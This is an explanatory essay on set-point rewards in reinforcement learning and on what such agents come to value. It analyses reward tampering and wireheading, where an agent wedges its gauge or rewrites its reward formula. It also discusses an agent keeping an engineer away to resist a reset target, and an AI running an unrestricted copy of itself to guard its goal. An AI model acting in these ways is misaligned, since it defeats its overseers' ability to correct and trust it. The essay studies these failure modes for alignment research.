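# What agents trained on set-point rewards come to value: the regulated variable, the reward signal or its correlates

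## What is a set-point reward, and what could an agent trained on one come to value?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by scoring what it does and changing the program so that well-scored behaviour becomes more likely. The score is called the reward. In most applications, more of the rewarded thing is always better, whether that is points, distance covered or tasks finished. With a set-point reward, the agent is instead rewarded for keeping some quantity near a target, as a thermostat keeps a room near a chosen temperature.

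The idea comes from physiology. Animals keep their body temperature, blood sugar and water balance within narrow bounds, which physiologists call homeostasis, and in the 1940s Clark Hull built a theory of motivation on the reduction of bodily needs. In 2014, Keramati and Gutkin turned this idea into a formal reward that a learning algorithm can use, in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. Researchers have since trained simulated creatures and robots on similar rewards. Some of these agents regulate themselves well, but that alone does not show whether they value the quantity they regulate or something correlated with it.

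### A forager and its gauge

In a simple example, a simulated animal lives in a field and has an energy store that holds up to 100 units and loses one at every time step. Red, sweet berries grow in the field, and each one adds ten units to the store. A gauge measures how much the store holds. The designer writes a reward meant to keep the store near 60 units.

The energy in the store is the regulated variable, written h, and the target of 60 is the set point, h*. The drive, D(h), is zero at the set point and grows with distance from it. If the designer uses plain distance, a forager with 40 units has a drive of 20. In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) require only that the drive be lowest at the set point and rise steadily with distance from it, so squared distance would also work.

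The gauge reading is the sensor's measurement of h. A designer can use it as an input to the agent, the reward formula, or both. The reward signal is the number that the training algorithm uses to change the agent. For the forager, it equals the fall in drive from one step to the next (a drive-reduction reward), though other designers use the negative of the drive at each step (a deviation penalty). The policy is the trained function, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. The forager observes what it sees and tastes, along with the gauge reading, and its actions include "step left" and "eat".

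Suppose the forager eats a berry, and ignore the one unit it burns while eating. If its store is at 40 units, the berry raises it to 50, the drive falls from 20 to 10, and the reward is +10. At 55 units, the same berry raises the store to 65, which is just as far from the target, so the reward is zero. At 60 units, it raises the store to 70, which is 10 units above the target, so the reward is −10.

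An agent rewarded +1 for every berry it eats does best by eating without pause. It has no use for the gauge, because the reading doesn't affect the reward for a berry. Under the set-point reward, the reading affects whether eating a berry raises or lowers the reward, and by how much, so a policy that ignored the gauge would do badly.

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, trained agents that closely resemble this forager. In one of their environments, a row of five positions with food at one end, the energy level falls by 0.003 per step and rises by 0.1 with each meal, so one meal offsets about 33 steps. The set point is zero, the drive is the square of the energy level, and the reward is 100 times the fall in drive. An episode ends if either of the two agents' levels leaves the range from −1 to 1. A single number serves as the energy level, the reading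 the policy receives and the quantity in the reward formula. The reading therefore could not stick or drift as the forager's gauge could, so those training runs could not have separated a concern for energy from a concern for the reading.

### From the berry to the weights

The forager's camera registers a red patch, and the agent walks towards it and bites. A taste sensor registers sweetness, and the berry's energy enters the store. The gauge reading climbs from 40 to 50, so the drive falls from 20 to 10 and the reward formula yields 10. The training algorithm then uses that 10 to adjust the network's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, which makes the agent more likely to repeat what it has just done.

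The agent could come to care about any link in this chain. It might care about red patches, about sweetness or, as the designer intended, about stored energy. It might care that the gauge reads 60, whatever the store holds, or that its drive is low. These last two are hard to tell apart in a forager with one need. The difference shows in an animal with several needs, because Keramati and Gutkin's drive combines them all into one number, so a gain on thirst can offset a loss on hunger. The agent might also care about the reward number, or even about the weight update, meaning how training changes it or leaves it alone.

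An agent can care about the weight update only if it can represent its own training, and a small berry-eating network has no obvious way to do that. More capable systems might be able to. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly uses a causal graph to sort the possible motivations of an AI system. The graph ends in the system having influence once its developers deploy it. Some motivations aim at that influence or at something just upstream of it, some aim at its consequences, and some combine more distant aims. All of them can produce behaviour that training favours.

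The order of the links depends partly on the agent's design. The forager's reward comes only after the gauge reading. In Keramati and Gutkin's model of animals, the reward comes at once, before digestion, and depends on an estimate, based on taste and smell, of what the food will do to the body. The body's state changes later, by the true amount. Keramati and Gutkin explain the appeal of saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories, as an overestimate of its effect on the body.

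In ordinary training every link holds. Every red thing in the field is a berry, every berry is sweet, every sweet thing adds ten units of energy, the gauge is accurate and the reward formula runs as written. A complication peculiar to set-point rewards is that redness predicts a positive reward when the forager is hungry but a negative one when it is full. Redness alone therefore predicts reward poorly, but redness together with a low reading predicts it just as well as a coming rise in stored energy does.

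### How the reward number changes the policy

Agents of this kind often learn by a policy-gradient method. The policy assigns a probability to each action, say 0.3 to eating and 0.7 to walking on, and the agent draws its action at random from those probabilities. The program logs every observation, action and reward. For each action it then adds up the rewards that followed, counting later ones for less; the total is the return. Next it works out how to nudge every weight in the network so as to make that action more probable in that situation, and it moves the weights by an amount proportional to the return. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the simplest version of this rule, known as REINFORCE:

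θ ← θ + η Σₖ γᵏ⁻¹ Gₖ ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ)

Here θ stands for the weights, η for a small step size, γ for the discount on later rewards, and π(aₖ | sₖ) for the probability the policy gave the action taken at step k. Gₖ is the return from step k onwards. The reward enters the rule only through Gₖ, as a multiplier. When Gₖ is negative, the rule moves the weights in the opposite direction, which makes the action less probable (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025).

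A deviation penalty is never above zero, so plain REINFORCE would make every action the agent tried less likely, some more than others. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, typically a learned prediction of the return, so that each update depends on whether things went better or worse than predicted. In a one-step example, if the predicted reward at 30 units is −30 and the forager eats and receives −20, the multiplier is +10 and eating becomes more likely, even though the reward was negative. Yoshida and Man used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that works with this kind of difference and also limits how far any one update can move the policy.

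The multiplier is a single number that doesn't record what produced it. Credit assignment, the part of learning that determines which computations and actions a reward strengthens or weakens, is therefore crude in a policy-gradient method. Suppose a hungry forager saw red on its left, turned left and ate. The update strengthens whatever in the network made those actions likely, which may include responses to redness, to the low reading, and to things on the left. Further episodes with berries on the right will remove the bias to the left. But if every nourishing thing is red, no number of episodes will replace a response to redness with a response to nourishment.

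OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial on policy optimization, includes working code in which the network never receives the reward as input. The network's input layer is exactly as wide as the observation. At every step, the environment returns an observation and a reward. The code passes the observation to the network and appends the reward to a list. When enough episodes have accumulated, the code uses the list to compute the multipliers for the update.

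A reward can shape an agent that never receives it as an input. Once training ends, the designer normally freezes the weights and could then delete the reward formula from the program without changing the forager's behavior. Removing the gauge could change that behavior, because the policy takes the gauge's reading as an input.

An experiment by Yoshida and Man shows that observing a quantity and being trained on it can have very different effects. Two simulated agents each have an energy state of High or Low, and only one of them can act: at each step it either eats or passes food to its partner. In one condition, the policy received the partner's energy state as an input, but the reward depended only on the agent's own state. The agent rarely passed food, and its episodes stayed as short as those of an agent without the extra input. In another condition, the reward included the partner's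 drive at half weight, but the policy had no access to the partner's state. Across 20 training runs, the agent passed food often and both agents stayed alive for long episodes. It may have come to value the partner's energy, but a mere habit of passing food would explain the result just as well.

*Models Don't “Get Reward”*, an essay on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the LessWrong forum, goes further. It argues that reward is a mechanism for selecting parameters, so a learned goal will be something other than getting more reward.

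The premise of *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, that reward is not an input to the model, holds for standard set-ups, with exceptions such as the Decision Transformer, which takes a desired return as an input. But its conclusion is too hasty, at least for the forager. The forager's reward is a fixed function of successive gauge readings, which it receives, so a network with a little memory could calculate the reward. Yoshida and Man's networks also have a second output, trained to predict future reward from the same internal layer that selects actions. An agent could therefore represent reward without receiving it as an input, but whether training would make reward its goal depends on more than the network's architecture.

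### What "to value" means

An agent values something, in the sense used here, if its choices keep tracking that thing after it is separated from whatever coincided with it in training. The forager values stored energy if its choices still follow stored energy when colour, taste, gauge reading and reward no longer match it. This definition does not depend on whether the agent has feelings. An agent can also value a mixture of things, as a forager does if it follows taste when berries are near and the gauge when they are not.

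The definition is limited because an agent can respond to stored energy only through some input. If the gauge is the forager's only evidence about its store, its choices can't show whether it cares about the energy or the reading. A second source of evidence would help, such as legs that slow down when energy runs low.

We can't tell what an agent values from how well it regulates during training, because a policy that seeks sweetness when its energy reading is low and a policy that seeks energy eat the same berries at the same times. Writers on the subject sometimes overlook this. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes a reward mapped to internal states as "aligning the agent's goals with its internal regulatory processes", but the mapping aligns only the reward with those processes. Keramati and Gutkin proved that, if later rewards count for less, the behaviour that collects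 the most reward also keeps deviations from the set point smallest. But their proof compares policies only by their behaviour, and policies with different aims can behave identically throughout training.

### Three accounts of the result

On the reward-maximizer account, training tends to produce an agent that pursues the reward signal itself. Such an agent would keep energy near 60 only to get reward, and would stop if it found an easier way to get the same reward.

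According to shard theory, training builds a collection of shards, which are learned pieces of decision-making that are triggered by context and each steer the agent towards some outcome. A forager might have one shard that steers it towards berries when the reading is low and another that steers it away from them when the reading is high, with no single goal governing both.

According to the learned-proxy account, the agent acquires a more unified goal, but that goal is a proxy, such as sweetness or the gauge reading, that correlated with reward in training and can stop tracking the regulated variable. A forager with such a goal regulates its energy well as long as the proxy tracks its energy level. If the proxy stops doing so, the forager still follows the proxy.

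## What does a set-point reward ask for if it is taken as a goal?

Suppose the forager took its reward formula as its goal and always chose the course with the largest total future reward. We could then work out its behavior from the formula alone. Under Keramati and Gutkin's formula, it would stay near the set point. Under formulas that look almost the same, it might starve itself on purpose or have no preference at all.

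### The drive when there are several needs

Keramati and Gutkin define the drive for any number of needs at once. Each need i has a level hᵢ and a set point hᵢ*, and the drive is

D(h) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

With n = m = 2, this is the straight-line distance from the set point. They prefer n > m > 1, which makes the drive rise more steeply the further the body is from it.

If n = 4, m = 2 and energy is the forager's only need, the drive is the squared distance from the set point. A berry eaten at 40 units earns 400 − 100 = 300, and the next one, eaten at 50, earns 100. If the forager is also 30 units short of water, the first berry earns only about 79, because thirst now makes up most of the drive and the berry doesn't reduce it. Animals behave similarly. *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2011) cites experiments in which thirst weakened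 responses for food and hunger weakened responses for water.

A drive of this shape also makes an agent risk-averse. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent could choose between two compartments that supplied the same energy on average. It learned to prefer the steadier one because rare large deviations reduced its reward more than frequent small ones did.

### Why the most rewarding policy stays near the set point

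Write Dₜ for D(hₜ), so that the drive-reduction reward is rₜ = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁. With a discount factor γ below 1, the agent's total is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice in this sum: with a minus sign when the agent arrives at it, and with a plus sign and one more factor of γ when the agent leaves it. D₁, for example, contributes −D₁ + γD₁, or −(1 − γ)D₁. Collecting terms gives

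Σₜ γᵗrₜ = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗDₜ₊₁

The agent can't change D₀, its drive at the start, and 1 − γ is a positive constant, so it can raise its total reward only by lowering the sum on the right, which is its total discounted future deviation. A policy that maximizes reward therefore also minimizes discounted deviation. This is Keramati and Gutkin's equivalence theorem, and it holds for any choice of drive.

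With γ = 0.9, a forager that starts with a drive of 4 and goes straight to the set point has drives of 4, 0, 0, 0 and earns a total reward of 4. If it strays first, its drives are 4, 8, 4, 0 and its rewards are −4, +4 and +4, for a discounted total of −4 + 3.6 + 3.24 = 2.84. The right-hand side of the formula gives the same total: 4 − 0.1 × (8 + 3.6) = 2.84.

The preference for the direct route comes entirely from discounting. With γ = 0.99 the detour earns 3.88, and with γ = 1 both routes earn exactly 4, because all the drives between the first and the last cancel out. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to an hour's walk in the hills between a drop-off point and a pickup point, where the walker gains reward with each step down and loses the same amount with each step up. Without discounting, every route earns the same total. A walker who discounts hurries down, stays at the bottom as long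 as possible and climbs out at the end.

The derivation assumes either that the process never ends and the drive stays bounded, or, as in Keramati and Gutkin's proof, that every path ends at the set point. If an episode instead stops after w steps with a nonzero drive D_w, the total contains an extra term, −γʷD_w, which equals the penalty for staying at that drive permanently. A drive-reduction reward therefore scores an agent that stops in a bad state as if it had stayed there forever. The theorem also requires the reward to reflect the true change in the body. Keramati and Gutkin's animals estimate a food's effect from its taste, so the guarantee holds for them only while that estimate is unbiased.

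In the original model, the body's state changes only when the agent acts, so an agent could reach its set point once and then do nothing. In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) let the body run down by itself and proved the theorem again in continuous time. In their version, the total reward equals the current drive plus ln γ times the discounted deviation. Since ln γ is negative (about −0.105 when γ is 0.9), it has the same role as −(1 − γ). Their learning algorithm estimates the discounted deviation directly, without using reward.

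Keramati and Gutkin describe reward maximization as a means to the more basic objective of homeostasis, but the equivalence of the two can't show which is the means.

### How nearby formulas differ

The table gives the total reward, with γ = 0.9, for four histories of the drive under four formulas. The first three histories go on forever. In the last, the episode ends after one step, at a drive of 8.

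| Reward at each step | 4, 0, 0, … | 4, 8, 4, 0, 0, … | 4, 8, 8, 8, … | 4, 8, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in drive: Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁ | 4 | 2.84 | −4 | −4 |
| Deviation penalty: −Dₜ₊₁ | 0 | −11.6 | −80 | −8 |
| Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁ | 4 | 4 | 4 | −3.2 |
| Relief only: the fall in drive, or zero if it rises | 4 | 6.84 | 0 | 0 |

The deviation penalty ranks the three endless histories in the same order as drive reduction does, because the drive-reduction total equals D₀ plus (1 − γ) times the penalty total. The two formulas are therefore interchangeable as goals for an endless task, although they cause different updates during training.

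The deviation penalty and the drive-reduction reward can favor different choices when the agent can end the episode. A deviation penalty is never positive, so no future can be worth more than one in which the rewards stop. Suppose a forager in a poor patch can do no better than hover 10 units below its set point. Under the penalty, its future is worth −100, while jumping into a pit that ends the episode is worth 0. Under the drive-reduction reward, hovering and jumping are both worth 0, and any prospect of getting closer to the set point makes staying alive the better choice. However, a forager whose condition is bound to get worse would still do better to jump. A designer who wants to keep the penalty can add a bonus for every step survived, or make the penalty for death at least as large as the total penalty for the worst possible life.

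The third formula differs from the first only by a factor of γ, but it gives every endless history the same total, D₀, provided the drive stays bounded. A forager stuck at a drive of 8 receives 8 − 7.2 = 0.8 at every step, and these rewards, once discounted, add up to exactly what it lost by getting there.

This is a special case of a result about shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that one kind of extra reward never changes which policy is best. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* give its form as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state, s is the state before the step and s′ is the state after it. If Φ is minus the drive, this becomes Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁. Using this term as the only reward is the same as adding it to a reward of zero. All policies are equally good under a reward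 of zero, so they remain equally good when the term is added.

The drive-reduction reward is this shaping term minus (1 − γ)Dₜ₊₁. In an endless task, only the subtracted term favours regulation. It penalises deviation by a tenth of Dₜ₊₁ when γ is 0.9 and by a hundredth when γ is 0.99.

Under the relief-only formula, the detour through a drive of 8 earns 6.84 and the direct route earns 4, because the formula rewards every recovery and doesn't penalize the decline before it. The original forager burns one unit per step and gains ten from a berry. If it eats at 55 units and drifts back down from 65, it stays about 2.5 units from its target on average. Waiting until 50 and eating its way back to 60 doubles both its average deviation and the relief it earns. If the forager could also burn off ten units at will, for example by running in circles, it would earn the most by alternating between running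 and eating. Under the ordinary drive-reduction reward, that cycle would be a net loss, because running from 60 down to 50 gives a reward of -10 and the berry that follows is worth only 9 after discounting.

Something close to this happened when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and the agent rode in circles. Klassen (2016) recounts the experiment, reported in 1998, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Ng and colleagues trace several known failures of shaping to extra rewards that lack the γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) form.

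A flat bonus for eating distorts the goal more subtly, by raising the set point. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a constant T to the reward for very palatable food, whatever the animal's state. They show that when the drive is squared distance, this is equivalent to raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the energy in one portion. A bonus of 100 per berry would raise the forager's target from 60 to 65. An agent that took this formula as its goal would regulate its energy precisely, but at a level the designer didn't choose.

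### The case for bounded goals

AI safety researchers became interested in set-point goals because of where unbounded goals might lead. The standard example is a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so no number is ever enough. Animals face a smaller version of this problem. One that always wanted more food would do well when food was scarce but eat itself to death when it was plentiful. Real appetites shrink as the stomach fills and then turn into aversion. This regulation is imperfect, as obesity shows wherever rich food is cheap, but thirst works so well that people rarely notice the regulation. A designer could add the same feedback to many other rewards, so that each further success is worth less and excess is penalized.

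*Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (Pihlakas and Three Laws, 2025) proposes giving an AI system several objectives of this kind. The reward is a deviation penalty in which each objective has a target and a weight, and the agent loses reward in proportion to the squared distance from each target. Squaring makes one large deviation worse than several small ones, so the agent can't compensate for neglecting one objective by overdoing another, just as extra food doesn't replace water. An agent that has made its 100 paperclips, and whose other variables are in range, would have no reason to make more. Pihlakas and Three Laws expect it to sit idle and to accept correction more readily than a maximizer would.

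The formula does imply a limit on paperclips, but the set point alone doesn't make an agent willing to be corrected. Suppose a forager's goal is to keep its store near 60. If an engineer reset the target to 80, the store would end up 20 units away from that goal, so the forager has a reason to keep the engineer away. The designer could instead measure deviation from whatever the target is at the time, but then the agent would gain by steering the target towards levels that are easy to hold. Pihlakas and Three Laws say that an agent should neither resist new targets nor bring them about, and they list the details of how to achieve this as an open problem.

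It is also doubtful that an agent would stay idle at its set point, because the goal covers the whole future. Keramati and Gutkin illustrate this with an experiment by Mansfield and Cunningham. Animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, and a distinctive cue came before each one. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated agent with a drive-reduction reward learned the same response. It acted while its temperature was still normal because doing so reduced the later deviation. A forager with exactly 60 units in store could likewise act to reduce future deviations.

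### A bounded goal need not bound effort

One reader of the post raised roughly this objection. Suppose an AI wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and is also lazy, in that every thought and action is slightly unpleasant to it. Its laziness would stop it from building a fortress around the bin to guard against some tiny risk, but it could cheaply rent a server and run a copy of itself without the laziness. The copy would work without rest to raise the probability of 100 paperclips from 99.99% to 99.9999% and beyond.

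The arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose our forager is at its set point, uses plain distance as its drive, and faces a one-in-a-thousand chance that thieves will empty its store at the next step and keep it empty. The drive would jump to 60 if they did, so the expected loss of reward is 0.06. A fence that makes theft ten times less likely reduces that loss by 0.054. A second identical fence reduces it by another 0.0054, and a third by 0.00054. Every added fence still reduces the loss a little, so an agent with no other concerns builds every fence it can. Replacing the set point with a comfortable range would make no difference, because the agent could always make leaving the range slightly less likely.

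A penalty of 0.01 per fence would stop the forager after the first one, which is the laziness meant in the objection. The copy gets around this penalty because its work doesn't reduce the original's reward. Discounting also limits how much defence is worth building, depending on γ. A loss 100 steps away counts for about 90% of its size with γ = 0.999, but only about 0.003% with γ = 0.9, which hardly justifies extensive defences.

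In the discussion under *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, the author accepts that an agent might build such a copy, and presents homeostasis as one necessary property of a safe agent among others. But the author disputes that the copy would have no downside for the original agent, which would be accountable for whatever the copy did. A well-designed agent would also have many objectives, so it would count harm to any of them against building a fortress, and walls, like other means to an end, would bring diminishing returns. The author adds that whoever ordered the 100 paperclips will presumably collect them, so the bin doesn't have to stay full. The objector had anticipated the point about many objectives, arguing that the AI can pursue its other objectives, such as eating lunch, while its copy builds the fortress.

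The objection seems right about the formula. A set point limits how much of something the agent wants, but not how many resources it will use to make sure it has that amount. The replies add terms to the reward for effort, side effects and the conduct of copies, which work only to the extent that the designer has foreseen what a fortress might damage. Pihlakas and Three Laws worry that, in the same way, an agent with a very strong safety objective might devote all available resources to verifying that it is safe, so they would give verification diminishing returns as well. Another commenter endorsed the proposal for agents of roughly human intelligence and speed that don't spawn large numbers of copies, which is a narrower claim than the post makes and easier to defend.

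Both sides of this exchange assume that the agent's goal matches the reward formula. The objector's AI wants 100 paperclips, and the agent that Pihlakas and Three Laws describe is content once its targets are met. Neither side argues that training on a set-point reward would produce an agent with that goal. If training left the forager wanting its gauge to read 60, it might build its fences around the gauge.

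## Would the trained agent pursue the reward signal itself?

Suppose the forager's gauge is a dial, and the forager finds that it can wedge the needle at 60. If it values stored energy, it should leave the needle alone, because a false reading makes it harder to know when to eat. If it values only the reward signal, it should use the wedge whenever that brings more reward. Researchers call this kind of interference wireheading, or reward tampering. Wedging the needle tampers with the inputs to the reward formula, but an agent can also tamper with the formula.

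### What the forager could gain by tampering

Under the drive-reduction reward, the forager's total reward is its starting drive minus a weighted average of all its later drives. The program calculates those drives from the gauge, so a false reading affects the total as much as a true one. Suppose the forager starts at 40 units, 20 below its target of 60. If berries are close by and it then hovers about 2.5 units from the target, it earns roughly 20 − 2.5 = 17.5. If it immediately wedges the gauge's needle at 60, it earns 20.

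However the forager tampers with the needle, its total reward from reductions in drive can't exceed its starting drive. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) proves that this limit holds for a similar reward with three needs, whatever the agent does. A forager that already regulates itself well starts with little drive, so it gains little from the wedge.

The reward from rewriting the formula has no such limit. A forager that could make the program output a reward of a million per step would get far more than it could by eating, and its set point would no longer restrain it.

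A designer can remove a planning agent's incentive to rewrite its reward formula. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose current-RF optimization, in which the agent evaluates possible futures with its current reward function. A future in which a new formula gives a million per step is then worth only what the current formula assigns to its gauge readings. But the current formula still depends on the gauge reading, so using the wedge would earn as much reward as before, and preventing that takes a further safeguard.

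### Planners built to maximize reward

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) works out what an ideal planner would do with something like the wedge. Their agent is modelled on AIXI, a theoretical design with unlimited computing power that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience. The agent's reward, a number between 0 and 1, is part of what it observes. The agent also has a "delusion box", which can alter its observations before they reach it.

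The agent is not certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes the agent would get the maximum reward of 1 if there were no box. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not before.

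We can rescale the forager's deviation penalty so that an empty store scores 0 and a store at the set point scores 1. A forager that stays 2.5 units from the set point scores about 0.96, and it will use the box by the time it is 96% sure that the box works. A forager that can get no closer than 30 units scores 0.5, and it will use the box by the time it is 67% sure. At a perfect score the threshold reaches 100%, and the argument no longer gives the forager a reason to use the box. A set point thus weakens the incentive to tamper only for an agent that can meet its needs without tampering.

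Ring and Orseau then let the environment modify the agent's program, so the agent can in effect die. In a simplified case, the policy that maximizes reward is also the best policy for an agent whose only goal is to keep its program intact. The reward-maximizing agent can use the box to collect a reward of 1 at every step, so it only needs to survive.

The forager would behave differently under either of its usual rewards. Once it has wedged the needle at 60, every later reward is zero whether it lives or dies, so it would have no reason to eat again. If the designer had added a bonus for each step survived, the forager would eat, but only to stay alive, and it might prefer a store of 100 to one of 60.

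These planners know how their reward works, or can find out. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that must infer its goal from what it observes. If people send it a large reward because something in the world pleases them, it may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them. No observation can refute this, because every reward it has received fits both hypotheses.

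The forager likewise can't tell whether its reward follows stored energy or the needle, because the two always agreed in training. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) considers a similar ambiguity, between a number typed at a keyboard and the satisfaction of the people who operate the system. It predicts that an ordinary Bayesian agent would try wireheading as an experiment, because the agent could then adopt whichever strategy the result favoured. Suppose that the wedge would gain the forager 2.5 if reward follows the needle, and that testing the wedge would lose it 0.1 if reward follows stored energy. The test is then worthwhile if the forager thinks the needle hypothesis is more than about 4% likely. A sufficiently pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst of the plausible hypotheses, would leave the needle alone.

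Cohen and colleagues say their argument needs a few assumptions, and it concerns an advanced agent that plans in an unknown environment. A small network that turns readings into bites does not obviously plan. To apply these results to it, one has to show that training would make it plan in this way, or at least behave as if it did.

### Why training might produce a reward maximizer

One argument relies on convergence theorems, which give conditions under which a learning method is guaranteed to find the most rewarding policy. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table with an estimated value V for every state and repeatedly applies the rule

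V(s) ← maxₐ [r(s, a) + γV(s′)]

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. Each pass carries information about reward one step further back. Suppose that a lever somewhere in the field pays 1,000. With γ = 0.99, a state from which the payment is 50 discounted steps away acquires a value of about 605, and the agent sets off for the lever. If the lever rewrites the reward formula, that makes no difference to the calculation.

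Another argument is that training favours policies that get more reward. A policy that understands its situation and does whatever it expects to be rewarded for scores the same as one that tries to do the task, as long as the reward and the task agree. Where they disagree, the reward-seeking policy scores higher, so over a long training run the updates should favour it.

This advantage is smaller than it seems when the reward bug is simple. Suppose the program mistakenly gives the forager a reward of 50 whenever it stands on a certain rock. A policy that seeks reward would stand on the rock, but so would a policy with a habit of standing there, which requires no concept of reward. Reward-seeking has a clear advantage only if training includes many different errors and the agent can anticipate new ones. That seems more likely for a language model trained on thousands of tasks than for a forager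 in one field.

### Turner's reply

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued that reward would probably not become the main goal of agents trained in this way. He defined a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward when the task isn't done to having the task done but getting no reward. Getting a lot of reward isn't enough to qualify. An agent that likes pizza would count only if it preferred the reward for eating pizza, without any pizza, to the pizza itself.

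His argument starts from what reward does during training. If a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a can, the robot's network is presumably processing information about trash and cans at those moments, and the update strengthens that processing. Later the robot learns that the button changes its network. Pressing the button would make the robot more inclined to press it again, but nothing in its training has made it want to change itself in that way, so it seems to have no reason to press it. By the same argument, the forager's updates don't give it a desire for the number in the update rule.

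Turner originally made a stronger claim, that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. Later in 2022 he withdrew this as a general claim about policy-gradient methods and wrote instead that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. The revised claim allows more scope for training to build new processing, including about reward, though Turner still considered this a less direct route than strengthening existing processing.

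He then argued that the convergence theorems don't apply to people. If they did, he wrote, a learning algorithm could force anyone to become a drug addict, because the value of a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world would propagate back to wherever they were. The theorems assume that the learner either has full information about the possible actions or tries them all often enough to learn their effects. A real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself. The forager can't learn the value of a wedge it has never used, unless it can work out the consequences some other way.

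Turner replied to the selection argument that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always goes along with reward. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. An agent that wants reward would score no higher than one that wants to reach the goal or one that wants to reach red objects. Turner also pointed out that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans don't care mainly about that.

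The point about equal selection holds only when the correlation is perfect. One critic objected at the time that this is an extremely strong condition, since real rewards often diverge from the task they are meant to represent. Suppose the forager's gauge reads 10 units too high in one episode out of 20. In those episodes, a forager that keeps its true store at 60 receives a penalty of 10 per step, while one that keeps the reading at 60 receives none. If the forager can sense its energy without the gauge, training will favour the reading over the energy. It still won't favour the reward number over the reading, because those two never differed in training. Mismatches therefore push the agent towards something closer to the reward, but they can't favour one target over another when the two always matched in training.

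Turner added that a capable agent might avoid wireheading on purpose. An agent that already cares about putting trash away could foresee that pressing the button would make it care about the button, and that less trash would then get put away. This argument works only if the agent can predict its own training and has acquired other goals before it presses the button. Turner accepted that an early accidental press would make further presses more likely, and he advised keeping the button out of reach until the agent understands what the button does.

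He also expected generally intelligent agents to care about reward to some degree. In a footnote he guessed that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry and needed the calories. If he is right, whether a person prefers the reward or the food may depend on how far they are from their set point.

### Gwern's objection and the choice of algorithm

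The writer Gwern objected that Turner's argument covers only a narrow class of learning algorithms. Many agents use a model of the world to compare possible futures rather than just repeating what training has strengthened, and some of them choose the future with the most reward. Gwern asked how a program that searches a tree of moves and scores the outcomes by reward could fail to optimize reward. He also argued that training without a model can produce an agent that plans, much as evolution produced animals that plan.

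Turner accepted the point about algorithms that search directly for reward, and agreed that AIXI would maximize its reward. He said he should have stated at the outset that he was writing about model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy without using a model of the world to plan.

They continued to disagree about AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go. It looks ahead with a tree search and uses a trained network to estimate how good the resulting positions are. Turner thought most of its skill comes from the network, whose estimates could reflect something that merely correlated with winning, such as capturing pieces. Gwern replied that the network only reduces the amount of search needed, and that with enough search the program reaches the real end of the game and any errors in the estimates disappear. He noted that programs of this type will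 give up pieces or territory when they are ahead to make a win more certain.

Gwern's example shows that search can correct a proxy. The programs he describes sacrifice material to win, so they don't simply value captures. But the example can't show that they value reward more than winning, because in these games a win and its reward are the same event. The search considers only legal moves, and no legal move changes the scoring program. A test would need a game in which the program could get the reward without winning.

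Four versions of the forager show how the training algorithm matters. If REINFORCE trains a plain policy, nothing in the finished network has to represent reward. PPO adds a critic, a second output that predicts future reward, and the policy can use or ignore the critic's features.

A forager trained by Q-learning is closer to the kind of agent Gwern has in mind. It learns to predict the total reward that would follow each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. A planning forager does the same for whole sequences of actions. If the planner contains the actual reward formula and a good model of the gauge, it can discover the advantage of the wedge without having tried it.

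Even these two pursue only the reward they predict. Suppose the planner learns its reward predictor from ordinary training, and the predictor comes to rely on the feeling of strength in the forager's legs. When the planner simulates wedging the needle, it will predict weak legs and little reward, so it will leave the needle alone. In that case the planner is pursuing a proxy for reward. The more accurately the predictor represents how the program calculates reward, including in situations that never came up in training, the more the planner will behave like a reward maximizer.

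Planning therefore makes reward-seeking easier but doesn't guarantee it. The same seems true of people, who also plan. Some pursue drugs despite serious harm to themselves, yet many say they would refuse to enter a machine that gave them a lifetime of simulated pleasure. But human brains do much besides learning from reward, as one of Turner's critics pointed out, so we can't infer much from people about a network trained with PPO.

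### A set-point agent with a reset button

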